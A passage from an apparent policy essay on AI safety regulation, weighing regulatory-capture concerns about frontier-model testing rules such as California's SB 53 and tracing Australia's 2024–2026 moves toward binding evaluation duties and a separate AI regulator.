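Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The worry is reasonable because if an evaluation costs $5 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up may have to give up. Large developers could also help to write tests that suit their own models. A law that accepts their existing reports as compliance, as SB 53 does, costs them little but costs newcomers more.

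Supporters can reply that rules for frontier developers leave most start-ups alone, because few of them train such models. The plan would also give the government power over the companies asking for it, including power to block their training. This is a good reply, but a company might still accept a heavy burden if it expected the burden to hurt its rivals more. The record of SB 53 is also mixed. Unions and safety groups supported it along with Anthropic, while much of the industry opposed it. Amendments then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept summaries of risk assessments for internal models confidential. If companies captured any part of the law, the amendments are more likely to reflect that than Anthropic's support is.

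Braithwaite thinks regulation is open to capture whenever it involves only the state and business, and wants third parties to take part. For AI testing, that could mean letting unions, academics or consumer groups see the full results and propose new test cases. Confidential evaluations by a small institute that recruits from the companies would be much easier to capture, no matter who had asked for the law.

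### Other countries

Governments also respond to one another. In a summary of his research at Northeastern University, David Lazer describes three ways they do so: they compete, for instance to attract capital; they adopt common standards so that their companies can sell abroad; and they learn from one another's experience.

Australia learned from other governments through its agreements with Britain and Canada, and its 2024 standard followed NIST's framework. But when Albanese announced the duties for frontier developers, he called Australia "a first mover in this space". New York's bias audit was the first of its kind in the world, so neither government was simply catching up with others. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California also differed from the European Union by requiring developers to publish information that the EU asks them to give to regulators.

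Shared testing methods could make tests more specific without making them stricter. If three institutes agree on how to test whether an agent respects access limits, each can run the same test, even if only one can compel a developer to submit to it.

### What holds governments back

Cost is the most common objection to stricter testing. Businesses in Australia asked for shorter guidance, and the 2025 version left out many of the testing instructions. New York's council still required employers that use covered tools to pay for an audit every year.

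Australia also seemed to fear losing investment in 2025, when the Productivity Commission warned about the economic cost of poorly designed rules. The Australian Government (2026) told a Senate inquiry in March that it wanted to be "a leading destination for AI investment". It said the country had attracted US$6.7 billion for data centres in 2024, the second-highest total in the world. Four months after addressing the inquiry, the prime minister announced binding rules for those data centres. OpenAI is helping to build a huge one outside Sydney, and the November duties would also apply to it. The government may have decided that investors would stay anyway, or that distrust was a greater danger than losing them.

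The same reply to the Senate inquiry expressed confidence in existing law and said the AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. By November, the government wanted a separate regulator for AI safety. New South Wales had legislated even though its general safety duty already covered digital systems.

That confidence contradicted the government's own consultation, which had found existing laws inadequate. Fraser points out that the government did not acknowledge the contradiction and abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation". He writes that the proposal "evaporated" when the industry minister changed. The change of minister fits the timing at least as well as the other explanations do.

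### How much a few cases can prove

Stricter testing requirements have more possible causes than there are governments to compare, and several of these causes often changed at once. Between June and November 2026, Australia had a security incident, a new parliamentary committee, a growing safety institute and a public argument about data centres. There is no way to test whether the duty to allow evaluations would have appeared without the incident.

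The cases are not independent either, because governments copy one another and deal with the same few companies. Most also involve governments that wrote or proposed rules. A fair test of whether incidents lead to rules must include incidents that were not followed by any, and those are harder to find.

A few cases can disprove a general claim. New York shows that a government can require a specific test without having technical expertise, and the July speech shows that the Medicare incident did not start Australia's return to binding rules. The order of events within one country can also support a narrower claim, such as a link between the incident and the evaluation duty. Establishing which cause usually matters most would require many more cases over a longer period. DeLeo and colleagues used 25 years of data because policy changes often take a decade or more to become visible, while Australia's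 whole sequence of proposals took just over two years.

Wang and colleagues say there is also little evidence yet on whether binding or voluntary AI rules work better. The Australian states could provide some. Most share the same model safety law, and their employers can buy the same rostering software, but New South Wales has acted ahead of the others. Researchers could compare rosters in its hospitals with those in neighbouring states, before and after its new duties start.
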